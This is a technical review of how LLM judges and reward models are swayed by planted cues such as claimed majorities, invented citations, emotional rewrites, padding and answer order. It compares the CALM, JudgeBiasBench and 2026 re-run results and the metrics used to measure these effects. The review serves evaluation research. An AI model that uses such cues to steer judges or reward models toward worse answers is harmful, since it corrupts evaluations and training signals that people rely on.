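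The permutation test compares the sizes of the two excesses, ignoring their signs. Adding 1 keeps the p-value above zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction then limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. The permutation test does not suit fallacy oversight, because the verdict should change in that case.

They use a bootstrap to show how precise each excess is. They draw items at random from the test, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, and then recalculate the excess. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. They draw whole items because prompts made from the same question tend to produce similar verdicts, and each question in the identity test has twelve prompts.

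Significance shows only that an excess is probably not zero. A judge that always repeats its verdicts has so little random variation that a handful of changes can be significant. Of the 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, leaving out fallacy oversight, 81 have a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also set a smallest effect of interest of 0.05, or 5 verdicts in 100. They speak of a bias only if the whole interval lies above it, which reduces the 81 to 43. Three results for typed decision models, in verdicts per 100, illustrate the rule:

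- Clef has an excess of 27 for claimed majorities, with an interval from 23 to 31, which counts as a bias.
- Jev's excess for identity notes is 2, with an interval from 1 to 4. This is significant but too small to count.
- Solar Decide's excess for citations on the worse answer is 8, but the interval runs from 3 to 14, so the result is unclear.

Solar Decide shows the fewest biases of the eight models, but the model is so inconsistent that seven of its twelve tests are unclear, and an unclear result does not mean that a bias is absent.

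The threshold of 0.05 is a judgment call, and the number of biases depends heavily on it. Including fallacy oversight, the eight models have 44 biases in 96 combinations, but they would have 70 at a threshold of 0.02 and 30 at 0.10. The rule also doesn't correct for the number of tests, so a few borderline biases may be false alarms.

### How the excess changes the ranking

The choice between RR and the excess matters most when judges differ in consistency. Lukassen and colleagues compared the median typed decision model with the median LLM judge of 2026 on the eleven tests in which the verdict should not change. The typed decision model is more robust in eight of these tests by RR, but in only three by the excess. The table shows the medians, with the excess calculated from rounded results and given in verdicts per 100.

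| Test | RR, typed decision models | RR, LLM judges | Excess, typed decision models | Excess, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 0.71 | 0.65 | 29 | 35 |
| Citation on the better answer | 0.74 | 0.63 | 26 | 29 |
| Padding of the better answer | 0.94 | 0.86 | 6 | 14 |
| Citation on the worse answer | 0.84 | 0.78 | 15 | 12 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.96 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Identity note | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.5 | 2 |
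| Neutral note | 0.95 | 0.94 | 4 | 2 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped answers | 0.83 | 0.93 | 14.5 | 3 |
| Claimed majority | 0.84 | 0.90 | 15.5 | 5 |
| Model names | 0.92 | 0.94 | 7.5 | 2 |

On the identity notes, Kev 4B has an RR of 0.91 and Claude Haiku 5.5 has an RR of 0.89, so Kev 4B is slightly more robust by that measure. But Kev 4B never changed a verdict on a repeated prompt, while Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9% of its verdicts. Subtracting those changes leaves an excess of 9 percentage points for Kev 4B and 2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reverses the ranking.

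The excess slightly favours inconsistent judges because it understates their biases. For citations on the worse answer, dividing each judge's excess by 2CR − 1 would raise the LLM judges' median from 12 to about 15, the same as for the typed decision models. The other large gaps, such as those for swapped answers and claimed majorities, are far too wide for this correction to close.

The same problem affects comparisons between LLM judges and ordinary software. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) had GPT-4o write 52 small judging programs and combined their results. Across four biases, the programs kept 64% of their verdicts, compared with 48% for the LLM judge Qwen2.5-14B. A program always gives the same result for the same input, but an LLM judge may change its verdict by chance. Without the LLM's consistency rate, it is unclear how much of the 16-point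 gap is due to bias.

### Measuring the direction

Two judges can have the same excess and opposite biases. For a citation on the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo has an excess of 13 and GPT-4o has one of 12. A second measure tells them apart, namely the change in the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue:

Direction = share of verdicts for that answer with the cue − share without it

The citation raised the answer's share by 12 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 13 points for GPT-4o.

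Random variation needs no correction here, because random changes in the two directions cancel on average, as in CoBBLEr's order scores. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* also uses this symmetry. It counts how often noise turns a neutral label into a biased one and how often it does the opposite, then uses a binomial test to check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

The measure can also distinguish a preference from confusion. If citations only confused the judge, its verdicts would become more random, which would help whichever answer had been losing. Adding a citation to the worse answer would then raise that answer's share. For the median typed decision model, adding a citation lowered an answer's share by 14 points when it was the worse answer and by 26 when it was the better one, so these models seem to have a preference against citations.

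But changes in opposite directions cancel, so a measure of direction cannot replace the excess. In the ten-item example, two verdicts moved to Assistant B and one moved away, so B's share rose by only 10 points even though three verdicts changed. Perplexity Decider, another typed decision model, changed 8 of 100 verdicts beyond chance when the answers swapped places, but its share of verdicts for the second position stayed the same.

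Huang and colleagues report how often the biased answer wins, which is a simpler measure of direction. This win rate can differ between biases even when consistency is similar. Qwen2.5-7B kept about 60% of its verdicts both when an answer gained attractive formatting and when it gained a false reference, but the biased answer won 45% of the time with the formatting and 80% with the false reference. A win rate is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how often the answer would have won without the cue.

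A judge that returns probabilities allows a finer measure. Let p be the probability of the answer with the cue on the original prompt, p̂ its probability with the cue in place, and p′ its probability on the repeated original prompt. Lukassen and colleagues calculate

Shift = average of (p̂ − p)

Noise floor = average of |p′ − p|

The noise floor is how far the probability moves when nothing has changed. It is 0.003 for the median typed decision model and about 0.10 for Solar Decide, so a shift of 0.05 is above the noise for most of these models but within it for Solar Decide.

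The shift also measures effects that don't change the verdict. If a claimed majority lowers the probability of the better answer from 0.95 to 0.70, the verdict, RR and the excess all stay the same. In the tests with swapped answers, claimed majorities, emotional tone and citations on the worse answer, the median typed decision model kept its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Using the probability as a training reward would pass these shifts on to the trained model.

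## CALM results for judge models of 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Ye and colleagues ran CALM on six judges: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-72B. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. But Lukassen and colleagues retested two of the six in October 2026, alongside newer models, so readers can check how well the results replicate.

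### Six judges in 2024

The table shows the robustness rate for nine of CALM's tests. The row for broken reasoning shows the share of verdicts that changed, as they should. The last two rows give the consistency rate on each question set.

| Test | ChatGPT | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | GLM-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 0.566 | 0.818 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.832 | 0.760 |
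| Model names | 0.862 | 0.858 | 0.868 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| Claimed majority | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.791 | 0.690 | 0.610 | 0.710 |
| Citation | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.865 | 0.779 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.713 | 0.729 | 0.790 | 0.814 | 0.878 | 0.785 |
| Identity note | 0.679 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.788 | 0.914 | 0.826 |
| Padding | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.977 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.884 |
| Emotional tone | 0.804 | 0.653 | 0.699 | 0.679 | 0.660 | 0.651 |
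| Broken reasoning (changed) | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.935 |
| Same prompt again, alignment set | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.925 | 0.884 | 0.915 | 0.904 |
| Same prompt again, fact-related set | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on five of the nine tests, and ChatGPT scored lowest on the same five. But ChatGPT was the most robust judge against emotional tone, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least robust against claims that most people prefer one answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the most advanced model is not necessarily the most reliable judge.

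Claude 3.5 Sonnet often changed its verdicts in response to claimed majorities, even though it could recognise such claims. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues asked models to look for planted biases in a judging prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the claimed majority in 92% of cases. The size of the claimed majority made little difference to its verdicts. It kept 56% of them when the claim was 60% and 63% when the claim was 90%.

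The scores for emotional tone average two cases with very different results. The five judges other than ChatGPT kept only 24 to 38% of their verdicts when GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better answer in a sad, angry or fearful tone, but more than 90% when it had rewritten the worse answer in one of these tones. These judges seem to rate emotional answers lower. A cheerful tone changed the fewest verdicts.

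Five of the six judges scored their own answers 4 to 9% higher than the other judges did, though a judge that is lenient with all answers would produce the same result. Showing judges how a model had revised an answer changed the average score by between −5.5% and +2.2%.

### Is bias stronger on the alignment set?

Ye and colleagues claim that bias is more pronounced on the alignment set than on the fact-related set. They suggest that the answers in the alignment set are closer in quality, so a cue can change the verdict more easily. The average robustness rate is lower on the alignment set for all six judges. But the judges also repeat fewer of their verdicts on that set when nothing has changed, and the chance-corrected Bias Impact Scores in the paper's appendix do not show the same pattern. The table gives these scores per 100 verdicts, averaged over the tests on each set. The last column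 leaves out emotional tone.

| Judge | Alignment set | Fact-related set | Fact-related set without tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21.1 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 6.5 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| GLM-4 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | 11.5 | 17.1 | 8.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-72B show stronger bias on the fact-related set than on the alignment set. This is because of the emotional tone test, one of only three on the fact-related set, which changed 19 to 34 verdicts per 100. Without that test, bias is stronger on the alignment set for all six judges, as the paper claims. The two sets have no tests in common, so the comparison reflects differences in the tests as much as in the questions.

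The explanation behind the claim has better support. Lukassen and colleagues used the probabilities of typed decision models to check whether cues mostly change close calls. Apart from emotional tone and citations on the better answer, cues changed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between tests, models and items, each additional 0.1 of confidence halved the odds of a change. Tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions, changing about half and 14% of the verdicts above 0.9, respectively.

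### The October 2026 re-run

Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own, which add citations to the better answer, padding to the better answer, and a neutral identity note. They tested seven LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o come from the original CALM study, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 date from 2026. Each judge received 15,195 requests, and eight typed decision models received the whole set in three formats.

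The table shows the excess per 100 verdicts. For broken reasoning, the excess counts the flaws the judge overlooked. Bold marks a bias, meaning the whole 95% interval lies above 5.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | **17** | **30** | **38** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **35** |
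| Citation on the better answer | 7 | **14** | **29** | **31** | **35** | **29** | **26** |
| Citation on the worse answer | **13** | **12** | **32** | **14** | 9 | 12 | **12** |
| Padding of the better answer | 7 | 4 | **19** | **14** | **13** | **10** | **17** |
| Padding of the worse answer | **16** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped answers | **37** | **21** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Claimed majority | **15** | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
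| Model names | **10** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Broken reasoning | **35** | 1 | 7 | 5 | **10** | 4 | 2 |
| Irrelevant fact | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | **7** | 1 | 4 |
| Identity note | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral note | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Mean | 14.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 9.7 |

Position bias has nearly disappeared in the 2026 LLM judges, none of which has an excess above 6. GPT-3.5 Turbo has an excess of 37 and GPT-4o one of 21, both in favour of the first answer. When the better answer moved from first to second place, its share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts fell by 42 percentage points. The instruction to ignore the order can't explain the decline in bias, since the older judges received it too. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, the interval extends above 5, so a small bias remains possible.

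The effect of claimed majorities also no longer counts as a bias in any 2026 LLM judge, but the margin is smaller. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed significantly more verdicts than chance would explain. Only GPT-6.1 Sol, with an excess of 1, seems to be unaffected by the claim. The size of the majority mattered more here than in 2024, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which kept 86% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was 60% and 75% when it was 90%.

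Emotional tone is the strongest bias in every 2026 LLM judge except Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are biased slightly more by citations on the better answer. As in 2024, nearly all of the effect of emotional tone comes from rewrites of the better answer. These rewrites lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 30%. Angry rewrites did the most damage, with the median judge keeping 20% of its verdicts.

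Six of the seven LLM judges in the re-run mark an answer down for an invented citation. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo still trusts invented sources, as the judges described by Ye and colleagues did. Adding an invented citation to the better answer lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges from 67% to 31%. Adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%, because marking down the answer with the citation then gives the right verdict. When added to the better answer, invented quotations and book references changed more verdicts than web addresses, which were also the least harmful type in 2024.

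The effect of padding has reversed in the same way. Padding the worse answer lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 72%, and padding the better answer raised it to 95%, so this judge favors longer answers. All five 2026 LLM judges penalize them, and padding the better answer lowered their median accuracy from 97% to 85%. On CALM's own padding test, however, the 2026 judges look almost unaffected, with an excess of 0 to 3.

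Whether LLM judges have become less biased overall since GPT-4o depends on which tests are counted. Over all twelve tests, GPT-4o's mean excess is 8.7 and the median for the 2026 judges is 9.7. On CALM's nine tests alone, the means calculated from the table have a median of about 7.4 for the newer judges, against 9.2 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the median 2026 judge each have a bias in four tests. The newer judges have mainly lost position bias and gained a bias against padding.

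### Typed decision models

Typed decision models show two biases that had mostly disappeared in the 2026 LLM judges. The table gives the typed decision models' excess when they receive CALM's prompt as one block of text, again with biases in bold.

| Test | Jev | Kev 4B | Tev1 4B | Solar Decide | D1 | Perplexity Decider | Clef | Clef Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | **37** | **39** | **25** | **24** | **35** | **29** | **29** | **27** |
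| Citation on the better answer | **29** | **22** | **23** | **12** | **30** | **38** | **34** | 8 |
| Citation on the worse answer | **12** | **15** | **15** | 8 | **18** | **16** | **17** | **12** |
| Padding of the better answer | **9** | **9** | 3 | 3 | **14** | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **10** |
| Swapped answers | **8** | **19** | **24** | **15** | **12** | **8** | **14** | **19** |
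| Claimed majority | **20** | **19** | 4 | 3 | 7 | **26** | **27** | **12** |
| Model names | 2 | **15** | **21** | 8 | **8** | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Broken reasoning | 2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | **12** |
| Irrelevant fact | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Identity note | 2 | **9** | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Neutral note | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 10.9 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 10.6 |

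All eight models have a position bias. Jev, Kev 4B, Tev1 4B, Clef and Clef Flash lean towards the second answer, while Solar Decide and D1 lean towards the first. Claims that a majority prefers one answer bias five of the eight models, and model names bias three.

Perplexity built Perplexity Decider from Qwen3.8-27B, and Cloudflare built Clef from the same model, which is also one of the LLM judges. Qwen3.8-27B has an excess of 6 for claimed majorities, against 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, so the conversion added a bias. The evidence for an added bias is weaker for swapped answers. Clef's excess is 14 and Qwen3.8-27B's is 6, but the swap changed about 14% of Clef's verdicts and 15% of Qwen3.8-27B's. The excess differs because Qwen3.8-27B also changes many verdicts on identical prompts, while Clef gives the same verdict every time.

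Lukassen and colleagues don't know whether the biases return because of the additional training, the form of the request, the missing explanation or the way the model's output becomes a verdict. The form of the request clearly matters for Clef, which kept 73% of its verdicts when the claimed majority was part of a single text and 93% when the claim had a separate field. But separate fields are not a general remedy, because with them the number of models with a majority bias rose from five to seven.

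Users can remove position bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. This changed the models' accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. It doubles the cost, but these models are cheap. The full set of requests cost $0.68 with Jev and $110.63 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Typed decision models and LLM judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind also did so in 27% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. For emotional tone, the figures were 75% and 12%. Some tone rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, so the test results depend partly on the particular rewrites. The rewrites may have altered more than the tone, but only human ratings of the same answers could show whether they did.

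### The same two judges, two years apart

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are the only judges in both studies. The table compares their robustness rates and, for broken reasoning, again gives the share of changed verdicts.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2026 | GPT-4o, 2024 | GPT-4o, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Model names | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
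| Emotional tone | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Broken reasoning | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claimed majority | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Citation | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Identity note | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The studies' results for swapped answers, model names and emotional tone agree closely. The studies ordered the answers differently, but this should not affect the results for swapped answers, because that test compares the two orders.

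The largest disagreement is over broken reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict on 92% of these items in 2024 and on 62% in 2026. The rewrites can't explain the gap, since both studies used the same ones, but three other differences might:

- Ye and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0.7, while Lukassen and colleagues ran these two at 0.
- The re-run shuffled the order of the answers, and the 2024 study may not have.
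- The 2024 study used a dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125), while the interface used in 2026 returned only the general name, so the two versions may differ.

The order of the answers could have raised or lowered the rate of overlooked flaws. In the re-run, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better answer in only 86% of the original pairs, so up to 14% of its verdicts may count as overlooked flaws although they were correct. If CALM always showed the better answer first, a judge that favours first answers would rarely have chosen the worse one in the original pairs. That would also explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 99.8% of its verdicts on the fact-related set in 2024 but only 97% in 2026, despite the lower temperature. However, the same preference should have made the judge less likely to abandon the better answer once it was broken. Neither study varied these factors separately, so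 the cause is unknown.

Four other tests showed much stronger effects in 2024 than in the 2026 re-run, and chance explains only part of the difference. For irrelevant facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's excess fell from 19 to 4, and GPT-4o's fell from 14 to 5. Both studies used all 439 alignment questions for this test and named each assistant in turn, so the choice of items isn't the reason. If the 2024 prompts followed the description in the CALM paper, they placed the note in the system prompt, which holds general instructions. The re-run sent everything as one user message, which may have given the note less weight. For citations, the most obvious difference is that the re-run replaced CALM's mismatched ones. For claimed majorities and identity notes, the 2024 study used 150 unspecified items, and the re-run used all 439.

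### Judges that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. This could make them better judges, because they have more opportunity to notice that a cue is irrelevant, but the extra reasoning could also produce a justification for following the cue.

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared the judging biases of reasoning models and ordinary models from the same families. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with the original Llama 3.3 70B. It also tested GPT-4o. The test items were 100 answer pairs from each of four preference datasets, all of which CALM also uses, and 100 exam questions from each of four subjects. On the exam questions, the model picks one of ten options and does not judge another model's text.

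DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on one of the preference datasets fell from 73% to 37% when it was told that a majority favoured the wrong answer. Averaged over the four preference datasets, DeepSeek-R1 kept 76.5% of its verdicts under such claims and DeepSeek-V3 kept 66.5%, while R1-70B kept 67% and Llama 3.3 70B kept 61%. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, kept 90%. Results on the exam questions were mixed. In maths and chemistry, DeepSeek-R1 was more robust than DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70B was less robust than Llama 3.3 70B. For history and psychology, the paper prints identical figures for each reasoning model, which looks like a copying error.

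In one example of reasoning going wrong, the question is what Corelli has a passion for, and both answers say music and romance. DeepSeek-R1 first states in its chain of thought that the facts are the same. It then takes a claim that 90% of people prefer Answer A as a sign that it has missed something, finds that A offers more context, and chooses A. The reasoning reads like an independent assessment, although the claim prompted the search for A's merits.

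Adding an invented source to the wrong answer often raised accuracy on the preference datasets. On one of them, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66% to 80% and DeepSeek-R1's from 68% to 81%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the source prompts the model to check the answer more carefully. A simpler explanation, from the 2026 re-run, is that many judges penalize invented citations wherever they appear. On the exam questions, the cue was a named professor's statement that a wrong option is correct, and it lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 69% to 52% in history.

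Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning models prefer the later of two answers, and that a superficial-reflection cue like the one in JudgeBiasBench strengthened this preference. But the preference was strongest in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Averaged over the preference datasets, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right answer about 35 percentage points more often when that answer came second, compared with 11 points for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues attributed this to shared training data.

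They tried three ways to reduce the biases:

| Method | Largest reduction, preference datasets | Largest reduction, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt that warns about the biases | 19% | 14% |
| Examples of unbiased judging in the prompt | 27% | Inconsistent |
| Instructions to reflect on the reasoning | 10% | 16% |

Reflection worked best for reasoning models, and examples helped ordinary models more on the preference datasets. These figures are the best results for each method, so typical gains are probably smaller.

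DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ in training as well as reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design, testing the small open model Qwen 3 4B with its reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off. They applied six perturbations based on CALM's to 1,000 items from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

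| Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claimed majority | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Model or expert identity | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic identity | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant fact | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

The average rose from about 85% without thinking to 91% with it. But Jayarao and colleagues did not resend the unchanged prompts, so some of the gain may only reflect better repeatability. The temperature also differed slightly, at 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it.

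The gain also depends on the type of question. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, which include maths and code, thinking raised the share of verdicts that survived a swap from 76% to 96%, and the judge's accuracy from 77% to 96%. On ordinary chat questions, the share that survived a swap was 95% with or without thinking. The most likely explanation is that a judge that has worked out which answer is correct has fewer close calls that a cue could change. On the harder chat questions, thinking made the judge slightly less robust to a claim about who wrote an answer (84%, against 86% without thinking).

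The judges in the 2026 re-run differed in how much they reasoned, although the re-run was not designed to test the effect of reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned before answering, at a low setting, because their providers do not allow users to turn reasoning off. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B wrote only the short explanation that CALM's prompt requests. All five had little or no position bias but reacted strongly to emotional tone and to citations on the better answer. Extended reasoning was therefore not necessary to avoid position bias, and a small amount of it did not prevent the other two biases in GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

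## JudgeBiasBench and suites for code and other languages

JudgeBiasBench, which Zhou and colleagues released in March 2026, tests whether a cue turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, whereas CALM tests whether the cue changes the verdict at all. Each pair of answers in JudgeBiasBench therefore needs a label that marks the better one.

### How the biased pairs are made

The pairs come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large dataset in which people compared two answers to the same request. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of their twelve bias types. Except in the length test, they skipped pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

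For the seven types about wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, adding the cue to the worse one and weakening or removing it in the better one. In the authority test, for example, it adds a reference to the worse answer and removes any from the better one. The other five types (claimed majority, the "wait" phrase between the answers, order, and the two kinds of identity phrase) need no rewriting.

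Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs and the pairs with identity phrases, and the benchmark kept only those on which Gemini's verdict matched the human label. This left 3,004 of 4,500 pairs. Adding the 1,500 pairs that skipped this check gives the 4,504 test items.

The check is meant to remove pairs in which the rewrite changed which answer is better. It can also remove pairs because the cue swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, or because Gemini 2.5 Pro already disagreed with the human label. The identity tests suggest that these other reasons are common, since the check removed 376 of those 1,000 pairs even though a short phrase about the author can hardly make a better answer worse. JudgeBiasBench therefore probably lacks some of the items on which strong judges are most easily swayed.

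Two PhD students examined 100 of the surviving rewritten pairs. They found the intended cue in 95 and agreed in 97 that the originally better answer was still better.

### The bias sensitivity rate

The score is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR):

BSR = (items judged correctly without the cue and wrongly with it) / (items judged correctly without the cue)

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right. When the cue is added, 8 of those 80 verdicts become wrong and 5 of the other 20 become right. The BSR is 8/80, or 10%, although accuracy fell by only 3 points.

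Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the unchanged prompts, so the score includes verdicts that change by chance. A judge that guessed at random would have a BSR of 50%.

They do report how many verdicts changed in each direction. Among GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, 1,087 went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so the cues clearly moved it towards the worse answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, and the cues lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points. One of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had 288 and 243, a difference that is not quite significant (p = 0.056). Reward models don't sample their output, so these changes must come from the rewritten texts and not from random variation in the output.

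BSR also doesn't detect judges that are biased against a cue. In the October 2026 re-run of CALM, most LLM judges marked answers down for invented citations. Such a judge would do very well on JudgeBiasBench because the citation is always on the worse answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's BSR of 3.1% for authority could mean that it ignores citations or that it penalizes them.

### Accuracy and bias side by side

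Zhou and colleagues tested eleven judges that write out a verdict and seven reward models. The table shows ten of them. The accuracy with the cue can be calculated from the counts of changed verdicts. The figures for reward models, which score each answer separately, leave out position, claimed majority and the "wait" phrase.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy without the cue (%) | Accuracy with the cue (%) | BSR (%) |
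|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General LLM | 83.9 | 81.8 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General LLM | 83.4 | 78.5 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | General LLM | 83.8 | 79.3 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | General LLM | 80.4 | 78.2 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General LLM | 75.8 | 65.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General LLM | 69.1 | 47.6 | 35.2 |
| JudgeLM 7B | LLM trained to judge | 53.4 | 42.7 | 31.6 |
| Prometheus 7B V2.0 | LLM trained to judge | 66.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |
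| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 83.0 | 81.5 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 83.1 | 68.9 | 23.3 |

Among the eleven judges that write a verdict, the more accurate ones tend to have a lower BSR, with a correlation of about −0.83. Part of this correlation comes from how BSR is measured, because a judge that is unsure which answer is better will change more verdicts whatever the cue.

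The relationship is much weaker among the reward models (about −0.39). Their accuracy is between 79 and 83%, while their BSR ranges from 11 to 27%. The two reward models in the table are equally accurate on the original pairs, but one is twice as sensitive to the cues as the other. Accuracy on clean data is therefore a reasonable first guide to how biased an LLM judge is, but it doesn't help much in choosing between good reward models.

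Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini to their reasoning. But Kimi K2 Instruct, which they don't class as a reasoning model, has nearly the same BSR as o4-mini, so general ability explains the results about as well.

Attractive formatting and claimed majorities affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with a BSR of about 20% for each. On average, the identity phrases affected the reward models more than the judges that write a verdict. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 changed 55% of its correct verdicts when the better answer began with a phrase about race. But JudgeBiasBench has no neutral phrase for comparison, so these models may be penalising any irrelevant opening remark, whatever group it names.

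### Training judges on biased examples

Zhou and colleagues also tried to remove the biases through training. For the wording and identity types, they had GPT-4o write additional wrong answers to existing questions. These answers look sound but contain subtle errors and display the cue prominently. For judges that write a verdict, training began with a few examples of GPT-4o's reasoning and continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded verdicts matching the label. Reward models learned to score the better answer above both the original worse answer and the new biased ones. The table compares these methods with training on ordinary preference data alone.

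| Judge | Training | Accuracy without the cue (%) | Accuracy with the cue (%) | BSR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes a verdict | None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| | Ordinary data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| | With biased examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary data | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| | With biased examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary data | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
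| | With biased examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

Compared with ordinary training, the BSR falls by about half for the judge that writes a verdict and by more than 60% for the two reward models. However, these judges are 5 to 6.5 points more accurate when the cue is present, which none of the 18 judges in the main comparison were. A judge that had learned to ignore the cues would do about equally well on both versions of a pair. With the cues, the trained Llama reward model beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is almost 6 points more accurate without them.

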